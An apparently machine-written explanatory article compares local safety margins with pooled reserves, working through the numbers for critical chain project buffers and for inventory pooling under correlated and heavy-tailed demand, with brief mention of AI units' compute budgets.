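# Local safety margins versus pooled reserves: where projects, inventories and AI systems should hold their slack

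## What a safety margin is and where it can be held

A safety margin is time, stock, money or compute that a planner holds beyond the expected need in case more is required. Builders keep spare days in a schedule, and shops stock more than they expect to sell. Almost every plan for uncertain work contains a margin, but planners have long disagreed about where to keep it.

Suppose five teams carry out a project's five tasks one after another. The manager can let each team add a few days to its own estimate, or she can ask each team for the time it expects to need, with nothing added, and put one block of spare days at the end of the project for whichever team runs late. The first approach uses local margins, which belong to the task, site or unit that may need them. The second uses a pooled reserve, which many tasks, sites or units share.

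Governments face the same choice with much larger sums. In 2003 a task force advising the US Department of Defense found that cost estimates for space programmes were unrealistically low. It recommended budgeting each programme at an "80/20" cost, in effect a sum with an 80% chance of being enough. Cincotta (2008), in *The Percentile Problem*, calculated that if the programmes' costs are independent, the combined budget for a whole portfolio has roughly a 98% chance of being enough. A margin that is sensible for each programme therefore gives the department as a whole far more protection than it asked for.

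### Estimates as distributions

Nobody knows in advance how long a task will take, so a planner can only offer a distribution, meaning the possible durations and the probability of each. Weekly demand for a product and the computing time an AI agent needs for a job also have distributions.

The mean is the average outcome over many repetitions. The median is the value that the outcome exceeds half the time. The standard deviation measures spread and is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A 90% estimate, or 90th percentile, is the value that the outcome stays at or below nine times out of ten.

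The mean and median are equal in the symmetric, bell-shaped normal distribution but differ when one tail is heavier. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example of 10,000 random draws from a distribution with a long right tail, with a mean of 1.001 and a median of 0.684. Schedules are usually skewed the same way. According to GAO's *Schedule Contingency*, guidance from the US government's audit office, programmes are more likely to finish late than early.

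The difference matters when estimates are added. The expected total is always the sum of the expected parts, but most likely values and percentiles generally don't add up this way. Cincotta takes five items, each costing between 1 and 5, with 2 the most likely. Adding the most likely values gives 10, but the total stays within 10 only about 4% of the time, and its mean is 13.33. Adding cautious estimates produces the opposite error, a total far more cautious than any of its parts. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call this kind of mistake the summation fallacy. They found it among professionals experienced in estimation, whose totals did not fit their own estimates for the separate tasks.

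### Five tasks of ten days

Suppose each of the five tasks has a mean duration of 10 days and a standard deviation of 3 days. The durations are normally distributed and independent, so a delay in one task doesn't change the probability of a delay in another. Real durations rarely meet these assumptions, but the assumptions keep the arithmetic exact, and it is easy to see later what happens when one of them fails.

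NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* puts the 90% estimate 1.282 standard deviations above the mean. Using one more decimal, the estimate for one task is 10 + 1.2816 × 3 = 13.84 days, so each team holds a local margin of 3.84 days. Five such margins total 19.2 days, which brings the plan to 69.2 days.

Now suppose the manager wants 90% confidence for the whole sequence and does not mind which task runs over. The expected total is 50 days. To find its spread, she adds the variances. Each task has a variance of 3² = 9, so the five together have a variance of 45, and the standard deviation of the total is √45, or 6.71 days. *Critical path or critical chain*, a paper from the Project Management Institute, gives the same rule for tasks in sequence: the means add, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the tasks' squared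 standard deviations. The pooled margin is 1.282 × 6.71 = 8.6 days, so the plan runs to 58.6 days.

| | Local margins | Pooled reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Expected duration | 50 days | 50 days |
| Margin held | 5 × 3.84 = 19.2 days | 8.6 days |
| Planned total | 69.2 days | 58.6 days |
| Chance that the sequence fits the plan | 99.8% | 90% |

When tasks are independent, their variances add but their standard deviations do not. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which two tasks miss their means. The square of their joint miss is (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. If the tasks are independent, the positive and negative values of *ab* cancel on average, leaving the averages of *a*² and *b*², which are the two variances. Padding each task separately in effect adds the standard deviations, giving 5 × 3 = 15 days, which is correct only if all five tasks always run late together and early together.

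In the last row of the table, pooling cuts the margin from 19.2 days to 8.6, but it also gives the project less protection. A total margin of 19.2 days is 2.87 standard deviations of the whole sequence, which gives 99.8% confidence, and a manager who wants that level needs 19.2 days in the pool as well. Pooling lets her choose the project's confidence level directly, whereas with padding it depends on what the separate cushions add up to. Padding also doesn't guarantee the individual dates, since the chance that all five tasks stay within their own 13.84 days is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

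Both plans also rely on the estimates, which are often unreliable. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a project whose planned date fell between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated finish dates. Trouble with steelwork and changes to equipment requirements then delayed it. Cincotta cites an average annual cost growth factor of 1.30 for US military aircraft programmes. He therefore recommends that each programme keep its 80% budget until estimators improve, although his own calculation suggests otherwise.

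His worry also applies to the five tasks. If each task really takes 13 days on average, not 10, the 58.6-day plan succeeds about 17% of the time and the 69.2-day plan about 74%. The extra padding was covering an undeclared error in the estimates. This supports a bigger margin, but it doesn't favor holding that margin task by task, because a pool of 19.2 days would have absorbed the error equally well.

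### Margin held, margin used, total consumed

Arguments about pooling go wrong most easily when they confuse three quantities. The margin held is what the planner sets aside before the outcome is known. For a schedule, GAO describes it as the gap between the date the last activity should finish and the date the programme has committed to. The margin used is the part of that gap that delays use up. TOCICO, a certification body for project and production managers, defines a "buffer burn rate" to track how fast this happens. The total consumed is everything the work takes in the end, including the expected need.

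If the five tasks need 8, 13, 9, 12 and 10 days, and each team starts as soon as the previous one finishes, the project takes 52 days under either plan. With local margins, the second and fourth teams together use 5 of the 19.2 days held. With a pooled reserve, the early finishes offset 3 of those 5 days, so the project uses 2 of the 8.6 days held.

Pooling changes how long the project actually takes if the teams' behaviour depends on the plan. If each padded team stretches its work to fill 13.84 days, the project takes 69.2 days, although the work needed only 52. If the teams work at their normal pace but each successor waits for its scheduled start date, the fifth task starts after 55.4 days and the project takes 65.4. Pooling would save time in both cases. Without such behaviour, it shortens the duration promised to the client but leaves the expected duration at 50 days.

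A margin can be costly even if nobody uses it. Safety stock, the inventory a firm holds against unusually high demand, takes up space and capital. Money reserved for one programme cannot pay for another, and Cincotta quotes the cost analyst Timothy Anderson, who complains that when every programme is funded at its 80th percentile, "Too much money gets tied up." So a planner may reasonably care about how much is held, regardless of how much is used.

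For a group of units that draw on common resources, the relevant sum is the aggregate accumulation, which is all the unused compute or money that the units and the centre together hold at one time. An AI unit is an agent, or group of agents, with its own tasks and its own claim on compute or money. Suppose five AI units each expect to spend $10,000 on compute, with a standard deviation of $3,000. Before any spending, the aggregate accumulation is about $69,200 with local margins and $58,600 with a pooled reserve.

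Counting only the slack that units hold would exaggerate the fall, because part of the money has moved to the centre. If the units also hold undeclared slack, the true total is higher still. A unit that holds little slack is not necessarily thrifty, because using spare compute on pointless runs reduces what it holds but raises what it consumes.

### Three positions

Advocates of pooling start from the arithmetic above and add a claim about behaviour. Those who favour critical chain scheduling, which moves the safety out of the separate tasks to the end of the project, argue that local padding is mostly wasted. *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) sets out this reasoning and then questions much of it. PMI's *Buffering against risk* states the principle that the project, not the task, owns the safety.

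Others would leave margins with the people who face the risk. They know the hazards of their task best and can use a margin at once, without requesting it or waiting for delivery from a distant warehouse. Even GAO, which prefers a single reserve just before the finish, accepts that a separate reserve may make sense before a key integration step that depends on several outside inputs.

A third camp distrusts any central reserve, even when the statistical case for pooling is strong, because units that expect a rescue have less reason to avoid overspending. Economists call this the soft budget constraint. On this view, holding a reserve changes how much the units will need from it.

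### What divides them

Much of the disagreement is about whether people use up margins even when they don't need them. The Parkinson effect is the tendency of work or spending to expand to fill the time or money allotted. When this effect is strong, people use up every day of padding, so moving margins out of their reach reduces the total consumed. Unused padding does little harm beyond the cost of holding it if the effect is weak. Herroelen and Leus remark that taking one's time when nothing urgent follows is not always harmful, since no workforce can stay under stress permanently.

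In the sum of 8.6 days, a task that ends two days early offsets one that ends two days late, which works only if the next team is ready to start early. If successors never start ahead of time, the sequence of 8, 13, 9, 12 and 10 days takes 55 days even with no padding, because the tasks of 8 and 9 days each occupy a full 10. The pool then loses 5 days instead of 2.

The saving from pooling also depends on whether shocks coincide. Independence made the term 2*ab* vanish. In general, the variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The covariance is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation ρ, which is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they move in step. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* reports that a handbook by the US Department of Defense and NASA recommends a default of 0.3 for estimators without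 better data. With ρ = 0.3 between every pair of the five tasks, the variance of the total rises from 45 to 99 and the pooled margin from 8.6 days to 12.8. With ρ = 1, the margin is 19.2 days and pooling saves nothing.

Du gives a teaching example in *Supply Chain Management* with eight weeks of demand for one product in two markets. In the first six weeks, changes in the two markets offset each other almost exactly, and combined demand stays between 78 and 81 units. In the seventh week demand drops to 18 in both markets, and in the eighth it jumps to 58 and 55. The separate standard deviations are 13.2 and 12.0, so the standard deviation of combined demand would be 17.8 if the markets were independent. It is actually 20.7, and nearly all of that comes from the last two weeks. Anyone who had set up a shared warehouse after week six would have thought pooling worked almost perfectly.

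Finally, it matters whether the holder of the reserve can refuse a request. GAO recommends that the programme manager hold the spare time and release it through a formal change process, so that its use is open and traceable. A record of who drew on the reserve is useful, but it does not by itself stop anyone from drawing on it. The figure of 8.6 days covers tasks that overrun by bad luck, but not teams that learn that every request succeeds and plan accordingly.

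## The case for pooling in projects: the critical chain method

Moving the five-task project's margin into one reserve cut the margin from 19.2 days to 8.6 by arithmetic alone. In *Critical Chain*, Goldratt (1997) argued that pooling saves much more, because people waste most of the time they add to their own tasks. The book is a novel in which a business-school professor and his students, all working managers, try to find out why their projects finish late. It gave critical chain scheduling its name and most of its rules.

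### Why padded projects still finish late

Workers gain little by finishing early but have to explain themselves if they finish late, so hardly anyone gives an estimate they have only an even chance of meeting. The managers in Goldratt's novel want an 80% or 90% chance. Task durations have long right tails, so a 90% estimate can be far above the median. In the novel it is about 200% above, so the managers plan 30 days for a task with a median of 10.

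Supervisors then add their own safety margins. In one student's example, two workers each ask for five days and their boss adds three, for a total of thirteen. Each further layer of management can do the same. Where top management habitually cuts every schedule by 20%, people inflate their estimates by 25% beforehand, which exactly cancels the cut.

Projects tend not to finish early, despite so much safety in the plan. In Goldratt's account, people who have won extra time put off starting, which he calls the student syndrome, and discover the difficulties only after the spare days have gone. Those who do finish early keep quiet because reporting it could get them a shorter allowance next time, and the next team is often busy elsewhere anyway. Delays therefore push back later tasks in full, while most of the time saved by early finishes is lost.

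He thinks multitasking probably does the most damage. Suppose an engineer has three ten-day jobs. If she does them in turn, each takes ten days from start to finish. If she switches jobs every five days to keep three project leaders happy, each takes 20 days. Switching delays the end of the first job from day 10 to day 20 and the second from day 20 to day 25, while the third still ends on day 30.

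Someone who pads his estimate, hides an early finish and helps whoever complains most is acting sensibly, not lazily, if his managers judge him task by task. But the client cares only about when the whole project ends, so Goldratt concludes that managers should protect that date rather than those of individual tasks.

Goldratt's argument is weakest where it infers waste from lateness. One of the students checks his company's records and finds that almost half the steps finished almost exactly on their estimates, while nearly a third ran 10 to 20% over. Goldratt concludes that the estimates were padded and that people used up the padding. But accurate or slightly optimistic estimates would produce much the same pattern, and the records are fictional in any case. Only experiments that give similar people different amounts of time can separate the two explanations.

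### Building the schedule

The planner first asks each team for two estimates, which PMI calls "safe" and "aggressive but achievable". She uses the second in the schedule, and the team should have about an even chance of meeting it. In the five-task example, this cuts the time scheduled for each task from 13.84 days to 10.

Teams resist having their estimates trimmed. When the novel's engineers hear that their trimmed times give them an even chance, some put the chance below 10%, and they calm down only after the project leader promises not to blame anyone for an overrun. The promise is necessary because about half of all tasks will overrun an even-odds estimate, and a manager who punishes overruns will soon get padded estimates again. *Critical Chain Project Management Theory and Practice* (Stratton, 2009) reviews criticism from Raz and colleagues, who suspected that moving time into a buffer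 would itself lead teams to inflate their estimates further.

Next the planner resolves conflicts over people and equipment. The traditional critical path is the longest sequence of tasks that must follow one another, ignoring limits on people and equipment. If the third and fourth of the five tasks do not depend on each other but need the same engineer, the traditional method schedules them side by side, and the critical path lasts 40 days. The engineer can do only one at a time, so the work takes 50 days, and all five tasks form the critical chain. Stratton notes that one critic traces the idea to Wiest's "critical sequence" of 1964, which predates the novel, though the same critic credits Goldratt with bringing the pieces together.

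Goldratt thinks it matters little which of the two tasks the engineer does first. He claims that clever sequencing changes the length of a project by less than half its buffer, so the gain is small compared with the uncertainty. Herroelen and Leus disagree. According to Stratton, they recommend exact search methods such as branch and bound, which software could run without managers having to understand the details.

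The planner puts the project buffer between the last task in the chain and the date promised to the client. Wherever a side branch joins the chain, she adds a feeding buffer, a smaller block of time that keeps a late branch from holding up the chain. Suppose two more tasks, with the same distribution as the others, must finish before the fifth task starts on day 40. They need 20 days, and their feeding buffer is 3.84 × √2 = 5.4 days, so the branch starts on day 14.6. If the branch runs more than 5.4 days late, the project buffer can absorb the rest.

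Resource buffers are reminders to the people who will work on the chain and, despite their name, contain no time. In the novel, these reminders go out a week, three days and one day before the work should arrive, so that the recipient can drop everything else when it does. Tukel and Rom (2006), in *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling*, point out that an engineer shared among several projects may have several critical tasks due at once. They suggest adding people or effort when work falls behind. In their simulations of 110 projects with 7 to 51 tasks, such help shortened the affected tasks by 20%, and all four rules they tried for sending it brought projects closer to their planned dates. These results depend on the extra effort being available and effective.

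### Running the project

Once the project starts, individual tasks have no due dates. The planner sets a start date for the first task of each chain or branch, and each later task on the critical chain begins as soon as the work arrives. Goldratt's reason for dropping due dates is that a worker with a two-week milestone regards the two weeks as his own, so a project leader who asks about progress after one week seems out of line. If the estimate has been trimmed so that the worker may well miss it, he has no spare time to waste, and the leader has good reason to ask.

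Workers report, preferably every day, how many days they still need rather than the percentage they have finished. In the novel, one team's daily reports go from four days to three, then to six when it runs into a problem, and then to one when it finds a shortcut. The next team uses these reports to know when to be ready.

The manager monitors the project by comparing the share of the buffer used with the share of the chain completed. If the first two of the five tasks take 25 days instead of 20, the project has used 5 of its 8.6 buffer days, or 58%, with only 40% of the chain complete. The remaining 3.6 days must cover overruns on three tasks whose total duration has a standard deviation of 5.2 days, so the chance of finishing on time has fallen from 90% to 76%. The manager should step in, perhaps by finding help for the third team or moving work to someone else.

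Suppose instead that the project loses the same five days over the first four tasks. It has again used 58% of the buffer, but 80% of the chain is complete. The remaining 3.6 days of buffer have to cover only one task, and the chance of finishing on time is 88%, so the manager can leave the fifth team alone.

A project that uses its buffer exactly in step with its progress becomes less likely to finish on time, though it may look safe. The chance of finishing on time is 84% when the project is 40% complete and has used 40% of its buffer, and 72% when both figures reach 80%. To keep the chance at 90%, the project can use only 23% of the buffer by the end of the second task and 55% by the end of the fourth.

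Stratton describes software that turns the comparison into green, yellow and red priorities, so that people who work on several projects know what to do first. Raz and colleagues objected that the most delayed project may not be the most valuable one. This matters if some projects will be late whatever anyone does.

A side branch may use up its feeding buffer and temporarily become the longest path to the end of the project. Goldratt would then focus on the late branch but keep the official critical chain, because changing it would mean moving many of the feeding buffers mid-project. Leach (1999), in *Critical chain project management improves project performance*, likewise presents the unchanging chain as one of the differences between the critical chain and critical path methods.

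### How large the buffer should be

Goldratt's own rule is crude. The planner halves every padded estimate and puts half of the time removed into the buffer, which then makes up a third of the new plan. Applied literally to the five tasks, the rule turns 69.2 days into 34.6 days of work and a 17.3-day buffer. The project has only a 61% chance of finishing within those 51.9 days. The rule treats half of each estimate as padding, but in this example only 28% is.

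*Critical chain buffer sizing* (Tenera, 2008) describes a variant that avoids the problem by calculating the buffer from the padding. The planner subtracts each team's unpadded estimate from its safe one, adds up the differences and uses half the total as the buffer. For the five tasks, this gives a buffer of 19.2 / 2 = 9.6 days and a plan of 59.6 days, with a 92% chance of success.

A second rule sets the buffer to the square root of the sum of the squares of the same differences. This gives √(5 × 3.84²) = 8.6 days, the same as the pooled margin calculated earlier, and a plan of 58.6 days. Both plans are about ten days shorter than the padded plan of 69.2 days.

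Newbold, who proposed a version of the root rule in 1998, assumed that the padding in a 90% estimate equals two standard deviations, which would give the project about a 98% chance of finishing on time. According to Tenera, Herroelen and Leus showed that the true figure is lower, so a planner who relies on Newbold's assumption will get a smaller buffer than expected.

The two rules differ by only a day with five tasks, but the gap widens as the chain grows. The table extends the example to chains of other lengths.

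| Tasks in the chain | Padding removed | Buffer by half rule (chance of success) | Buffer by root rule (chance of success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 days | 1.9 days (74%) | 3.8 days (90%) |
| 4 | 15.4 days | 7.7 days (90%) | 7.7 days (90%) |
| 5 | 19.2 days | 9.6 days (92%) | 8.6 days (90%) |
| 20 | 76.9 days | 38.4 days (99.8%) | 17.2 days (90%) |
| 100 | 384.5 days | 192.2 days (almost 100%) | 38.4 days (90%) |

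For equal tasks, the half rule adds the same amount of buffer per task, whereas under the root rule a chain four times as long needs only twice the buffer. The two rules give the same buffer for a chain of four equal tasks. If the tasks are unequal, the root rule gives more weight to the most uncertain ones. *Buffer Sizing for Constrained Networks* (Wray, 2004) reproduces an example from Leach with four tasks and differences of 5, 7, 2 and 5 days. The half rule gives a buffer of 9.5 days and the root rule 10.1.

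Simulation studies have mostly found against the half rule. Herroelen and Leus tested critical chain scheduling on benchmark problems and found that the half rule can seriously overestimate the protection a project needs. Tukel and Rom add that the root rule did better in the same work, especially for larger projects.

Tenera compared both rules with her own method on 15 networks of 30, 60 or 120 tasks, most with right-skewed durations. In her method, the planner simulates the whole network many times and sets each buffer to cover 95% of the outcomes. The half rule generally produced the largest project buffers and her method the smallest, and no project overran its buffer under any of the three. However, she used the longest possible duration of each task as its safe estimate, so both rules were applied to more padding than a 90% estimate would have supplied.

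*An investigation of buffer sizing techniques in critical chain scheduling* introduces two rules for sizing feeding buffers, one based on how scarce people and equipment are and the other on how complex the project network is. In simulations, both rules produced smaller buffers.

A planner with good estimates of spread should therefore simulate the network, or use the root rule if she cannot. The root rule assumes that delays are independent, which can make the buffer too small for long chains, so she needs some protection against that error. Leach's guidelines, as listed by Wray, recommend at least ten tasks on the chain, none longer than a fifth of it, and a buffer of at least 25% of the chain's length whatever the formula gives. For the five tasks, that minimum is 12.5 days, close to the 12.8 needed if delays had a correlation of 0.3. Stratton concedes that the one-third buffer has no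 scientific basis but values its simplicity, since managers may be more willing to work with a rule they understand.

### When durations are skewed

Writers on critical chain often treat the 50% estimate, or median, as interchangeable with the average. Tukel and Rom's first planning step is to find the 50% estimate, which they describe as the average duration. The two are equal for the normally distributed durations in the five-task example, but when durations are skewed to the right, a plan made of medians leaves out part of the expected work.

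When task durations follow a lognormal distribution, as in Tukel and Rom's simulations, adding up the medians underestimates the average total. A duration is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. If the median is *M* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the mean is *M* × exp(σ²/2). For a median of 10 days and σ = 0.6, the middle of the three values they tested, the mean is 10 × exp(0.18) = 11.97 days and the 90% estimate is 21.6 days. The medians of five such tasks add up to 50 days, but the tasks take 59.9 days in total on average.

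The root rule now gives a buffer of 11.6 × √5 = 25.9 days, where 11.6 is the gap in days between each task's safe estimate and its median. The first 9.9 days of that buffer only cover expected work that the median estimates leave out. The 75.9-day plan therefore has a roughly 84% chance of success, not 90%, and the chance is much lower for longer chains.

| | 5 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
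| Sum of medians | 50 days | 200 days | 1,000 days |
| Expected total | 59.9 days | 239 days | 1,197 days |
| Root-rule plan from medians (chance of success) | 75.9 days (84%) | 252 days (66%) | 1,116 days (15%) |
| Root-rule plan from means (chance of success) | 81.3 days (89%) | 282 days (89%) | 1,293 days (89%) |

The missing work grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the root-rule buffer grows only with the square root of that number. With these figures, any chain of more than 34 tasks gets a plan shorter than its expected duration. The buffer should therefore include both the difference between mean and median, summed over all the tasks, and a margin for the spread of the total around its mean. For the five tasks and a 90% chance of finishing on time, these parts are 9.9 and about 23 days, so the buffer should be about 33 days rather than the 25.9 given by the root rule.

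Goldratt's claim of 200% safety implies even more skew. If a lognormal task's 90% estimate is three times its median, σ must be about 0.86. A task with a median of 10 days then has a mean of 14.4, so five tasks take 72 days on average, not the 50 days their medians add up to. Goldratt's halving rule happens to work even with this much skew. The engineers in the novel refuse to cut their estimates to a third, which would be the median, and settle for half. This cuts a task padded to 30 days to 15, slightly more than the mean. Five tasks and their buffer then come to 112.5 days, compared with 150 in the padded plan, and the chance of finishing within that time is close to 90%. The same rule gave a 61% chance in the original example, where the tasks had less padding.

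Pooling still saves time when task durations are skewed. With σ = 0.6, five separate 90% estimates add up to 108 days, while a project with a single reserve has a 90% chance of finishing within about 83. A manager can still give her teams the median durations as targets, as long as she calculates the client's date from the means.

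## The case for pooling in inventories: the square-root law and correlated demand

In a project, one team's spare day helps the next team only if that team is ready to start early. Stock is easier to share, because a crate that one shop doesn't need can go to another shop's customers. Inventory theory therefore gives the clearest case for pooling, and that case doesn't depend on whether anyone wastes time.

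### Eppen's model

Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, compared a firm that keeps a separate stock at each of several sites with a firm that serves all of them from one central stock. The newsboy has to buy his papers in the morning, before he knows how many he can sell. Each of Eppen's *n* sites has the same problem for a single period, with normally distributed demand of mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every unit left over costs *h*, and every unit short costs *p*.

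Suppose a site already has *q* units and is considering one more. If demand turns out to be *q* or less, which has probability *F*(*q*), the extra unit is left over and costs *h*. Otherwise it prevents a shortage and saves *p*. Adding units pays until the two effects balance, at *h* × *F*(*q*) = *p* × (1 − *F*(*q*)), so the best stock *q*\* satisfies

*F*(*q*\*) = *p* / (*p* + *h*).

If each leftover unit costs $1 and each unit of unmet demand costs $19, the site should hold enough stock to meet all demand with probability 19/20, or 95%. For normally distributed demand, this stock is μ + *k*σ with *k* = 1.645. The safety stock is *k*σ, and *k* is called the safety factor.

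The expected cost also depends on σ but not on μ. Stock and demand both include μ, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a surplus or shortage proportional to σ. The expected cost of one site is therefore *K*σ, where *K* depends only on *h* and *p*. With costs of $1 and $19, *K* is 2.06.

Separate stocks at *n* sites cost *n* times as much, or *nK*σ. A single store serves the total demand, which is also normally distributed. If demand is independent across sites, the variances add to *n*σ², so the standard deviation of the total is √*n* × σ. The store uses the same *k* and *K*, so its expected cost is √*n* × *K*σ. Pooling therefore divides both the safety stock and the expected cost by √*n*.

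Suppose nine warehouses have independent weekly demand, each with a standard deviation of 20 units, and a service target of 95%. Each warehouse needs 1.645 × 20 = 32.9 units of safety stock. A single warehouse serving all the demand faces a standard deviation of 3 × 20 = 60 units and needs 1.645 × 60 = 98.7 units.

| | Nine separate stocks | One pooled stock |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stock | 296 units | 99 units |
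| Expected surplus per week | 300 units | 100 units |
| Expected shortage per week | 3.8 units | 1.3 units |
| Expected cost per week | $371 | $124 |
| Chance that no customer goes short | 63% | 95% |

In the five-task project, a smaller pooled margin lowered the chance of success, because one team's unused days could cover another's delay even without pooling. Separate warehouses can't cover each other's shortages, so the chance that all nine have enough stock is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Pooling the stock improves service and reduces the margin.

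Eppen's comparison leaves out the extra cost of delivering from a central store. If each warehouse sells 100 units a week on average, the saving of $247 is about 27 cents per unit sold. If central delivery adds more than that per unit, the firm is better off with nine separate stocks.

### Safety stock and total stock

Textbooks often use the name "square-root law" for a broader claim, that a system's total inventory is proportional to the square root of the number of places that stock the product. Maister (1976) examined this claim in *Centralisation of Inventories and the "Square Root Law"*. If it holds, a firm that replaces nine warehouses with one cuts its whole stock by two thirds, not just the part it holds against uncertainty.

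The rest of the stock is mostly cycle stock, which a warehouse holds because goods arrive in batches. A warehouse that orders *q* units at a time and uses them steadily holds *q*/2 units of cycle stock on average. In *A Reappraisal of the Square Root Law*, Das (1978) wrote that earlier writers had applied the law only to safety stock, and doubted that Maister could extend it to cycle stock.

The extension works if each warehouse orders the economic order quantity, the batch size that minimises the combined cost of ordering and storage, which grows with the square root of demand. A central warehouse with the demand of nine equal warehouses then orders three times as much at once as each of them would, so it holds a third of their combined cycle stock.

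But consumer goods usually travel by lorry, and the economic order quantity is typically more than a lorry can carry. Fleischmann (2016), in *The impact of the number of parallel warehouses on total inventory*, therefore assumes full lorries of 34 pallets. In one of his examples, with total demand of 100 pallets a day, nine warehouses have an average cycle stock of 9 × 17 = 153 pallets and a single warehouse has 17. The square-root law predicts 51 for the single warehouse, so it understates the saving. With 15 or more warehouses, each is too small to use a full load within five days, and the total stays at 250 pallets however many there are. Merging warehouses then saves no cycle stock unless fewer than 15 remain, although the law predicts a saving.

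| | Eppen's result | Maister's law |
|---|---|---|
| What grows with √*n* | Safety stock and the expected cost of surplus and shortage | Total stock, including cycle stock |
| Demand | Normal, identical and uncorrelated across sites | Uncorrelated across sites |
| Period | One, with no reordering | Many, with repeated orders |
| Order size | Plays no part | Proportional to the square root of a site's demand |
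| Safety factor *k* | Set by *h* and *p* | The same for any number of sites |

Even for safety stock, a firm need not keep *k* constant. Many firms target the fill rate, the share of demand they meet directly from stock, rather than the chance of running out. In the example, pooling reduces the expected shortage from 3.8 units a week to 1.3, so a firm content with its old fill rate could lower *k* to about 1.15 and hold 69 units centrally instead of 99. In *An empirical examination of the assumptions of the Square Root Law*, Oeser and Romano (2016) found that most of the 280 German companies they studied did not meet all of the law's conditions.

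### When demand moves together

Independence is the condition that matters most. A cold spell raises demand for heaters in every town of a region, and a recession lowers demand for new cars nearly everywhere. Suppose every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ. The variance of total demand then contains *n* terms of σ², one for each site, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. The standard deviation of the total is

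σ × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

Separate stocks in effect add the standard deviations, giving *n*σ. Dividing the first by the second gives the pooled share, the fraction of the separate safety stocks that a pool needs for the same *k*:

pooled share = √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

For nine warehouses with ρ = 0.25, the share is √(3/9) = 0.577, so the pool needs 171 units rather than 99. For five tasks with ρ = 0.3, the share is √(2.2/5) = 0.663, which reduces the project's 19.2 days of local margin to the 12.8-day buffer found earlier.

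| Number of sites | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| 5 | 45% | 53% | 63% | 87% |
| 9 | 33% | 45% | 58% | 86% |
| 25 | 20% | 37% | 53% | 84% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 51% | 84% |
| No limit | 0% | 32% | 50% | 84% |

As *n* grows, the share falls toward √ρ but never below it, because pooling can't cancel demand shocks that all sites have in common. Each site's demand can be split into a common shock and a shock of its own. With ρ = 0.25, the common shock has a standard deviation of 10 units per site, or 90 for the nine together, because it hits all of them at once. The sites' own shocks partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is 52. Adding more sites reduces the standard deviation per site of these combined own shocks, but that of the common shock stays at 10 units.

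A firm with correlated sites gets most of the benefit from merging the first few. With ρ = 0.25, pooling a hundred sites instead of nine lowers the safety stock needed only from 58% to 51% of what separate sites would hold. If the firm groups its nine warehouses into three regional stores, it needs 209 units of safety stock. This achieves more than two thirds of the saving from a single store and keeps the goods closer to customers.

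If a planner overlooks the correlation and holds 99 units centrally when ρ is actually 0.25, the chance of meeting all demand falls from 95% to 83%, and the central store runs out about one week in six instead of one in twenty. If she had kept the stock local, each warehouse would still have its 95%, because a site's own stock depends only on its own demand. Local margins cost more but don't require an estimate of ρ.

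Negative correlation reduces the pooled cost. In the same formula, the cost falls to zero at ρ = −1/(*n* − 1), the lowest correlation that every pair among *n* sites can share, because the sites' deviations then always sum to zero. Two sites need a correlation of −1 for this, while nine need only −0.125 between every pair. *Aggregation Of Uncertainty And Multivariate Dependence* (Corbett and Rajaram, 2011) also gives this formula.

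### Demand that isn't normal

The formula with ρ relies on demand being normally distributed. For other distributions, a single correlation coefficient may not capture important features of how demands are related, as in Du's example, where two markets offset each other for six weeks and then fell and rose together. Corbett and Rajaram asked whether stronger dependence still makes pooling less valuable when demand can have almost any distribution.

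Corbett and Rajaram start from the fact that the cost of surplus and shortage is a convex function of total demand, so spreading the total out around the same mean can only raise the expected cost. If one pattern of dependence spreads the total out more than another in this sense, it makes the pool more expensive at every stock level, and so at the best stock level too. They concede that this step is almost a tautology, and the substantive question is which kinds of dependence spread the total out.

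For this they use a copula, a function that describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each behaves on its own. Two demands are more concordant if they are more likely to be high together or low together. With two sites, greater concordance always raises the cost of the pool, whatever the distribution of demand at each site. With more sites, they prove the result for the normal copula, in which correlations between pairs describe all the dependence. The cost of the pool then rises if some pairs become more correlated and none become less so.

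These theorems give the direction of the effect but not its size. A manager with skewed, correlated demand knows that pooling will save less than it would if demands were independent, but she has to simulate to find out how much.

### Heavy tails

Even independent demands may offset each other poorly if a few of them are enormous. *Inventory Pooling Under Heavy-Tailed Demand* (Bimpikis and Markakis, 2016) replaces Eppen's normal demand with stable distributions, a family in which the sum of several independent demands has the same shape as each one. When the tail exponent α is below 2, the probability that demand exceeds a large value *x* is roughly proportional to 1/*x*^α, so a smaller α means more frequent extremes. At α = 2 the distribution is normal.

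In this family the spread of a total of *n* demands grows with *n*^(1/α), not with √*n*. Separate stocks still cost *n* times as much as one site, so pooling divides the cost and the safety stock by

*n* / *n*^(1/α) = *n*^((α − 1)/α).

With α = 2, this factor is √*n*, as in Eppen's model. With 16 sites and α = 1.2, it is 16^(1/6), or about 1.6, whereas the square-root rule gives 4. As α approaches 1, the gain disappears. An unusually high total usually comes from fairly busy weeks at several sites when demands are normal, but from an extremely busy week at a single site when they have heavy tails, and a few quiet weeks elsewhere hardly offset a week like that.

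Real demand is never negative and never infinite, so the formula is an approximation. Bimpikis and Markakis therefore also simulated several better-known distributions, as well as power laws, which have the same kind of tail but are easier to work with. The table gives the ratio of separate to pooled cost.

| Demand | 10 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Exponential | 2.78 | 6.16 |
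| Lognormal | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Power law, α = 1.9 | 1.84 (formula: 2.97) | 3.22 (formula: 6.38) |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 1.50 (formula: 1.47) | 2.04 (formula: 1.92) |

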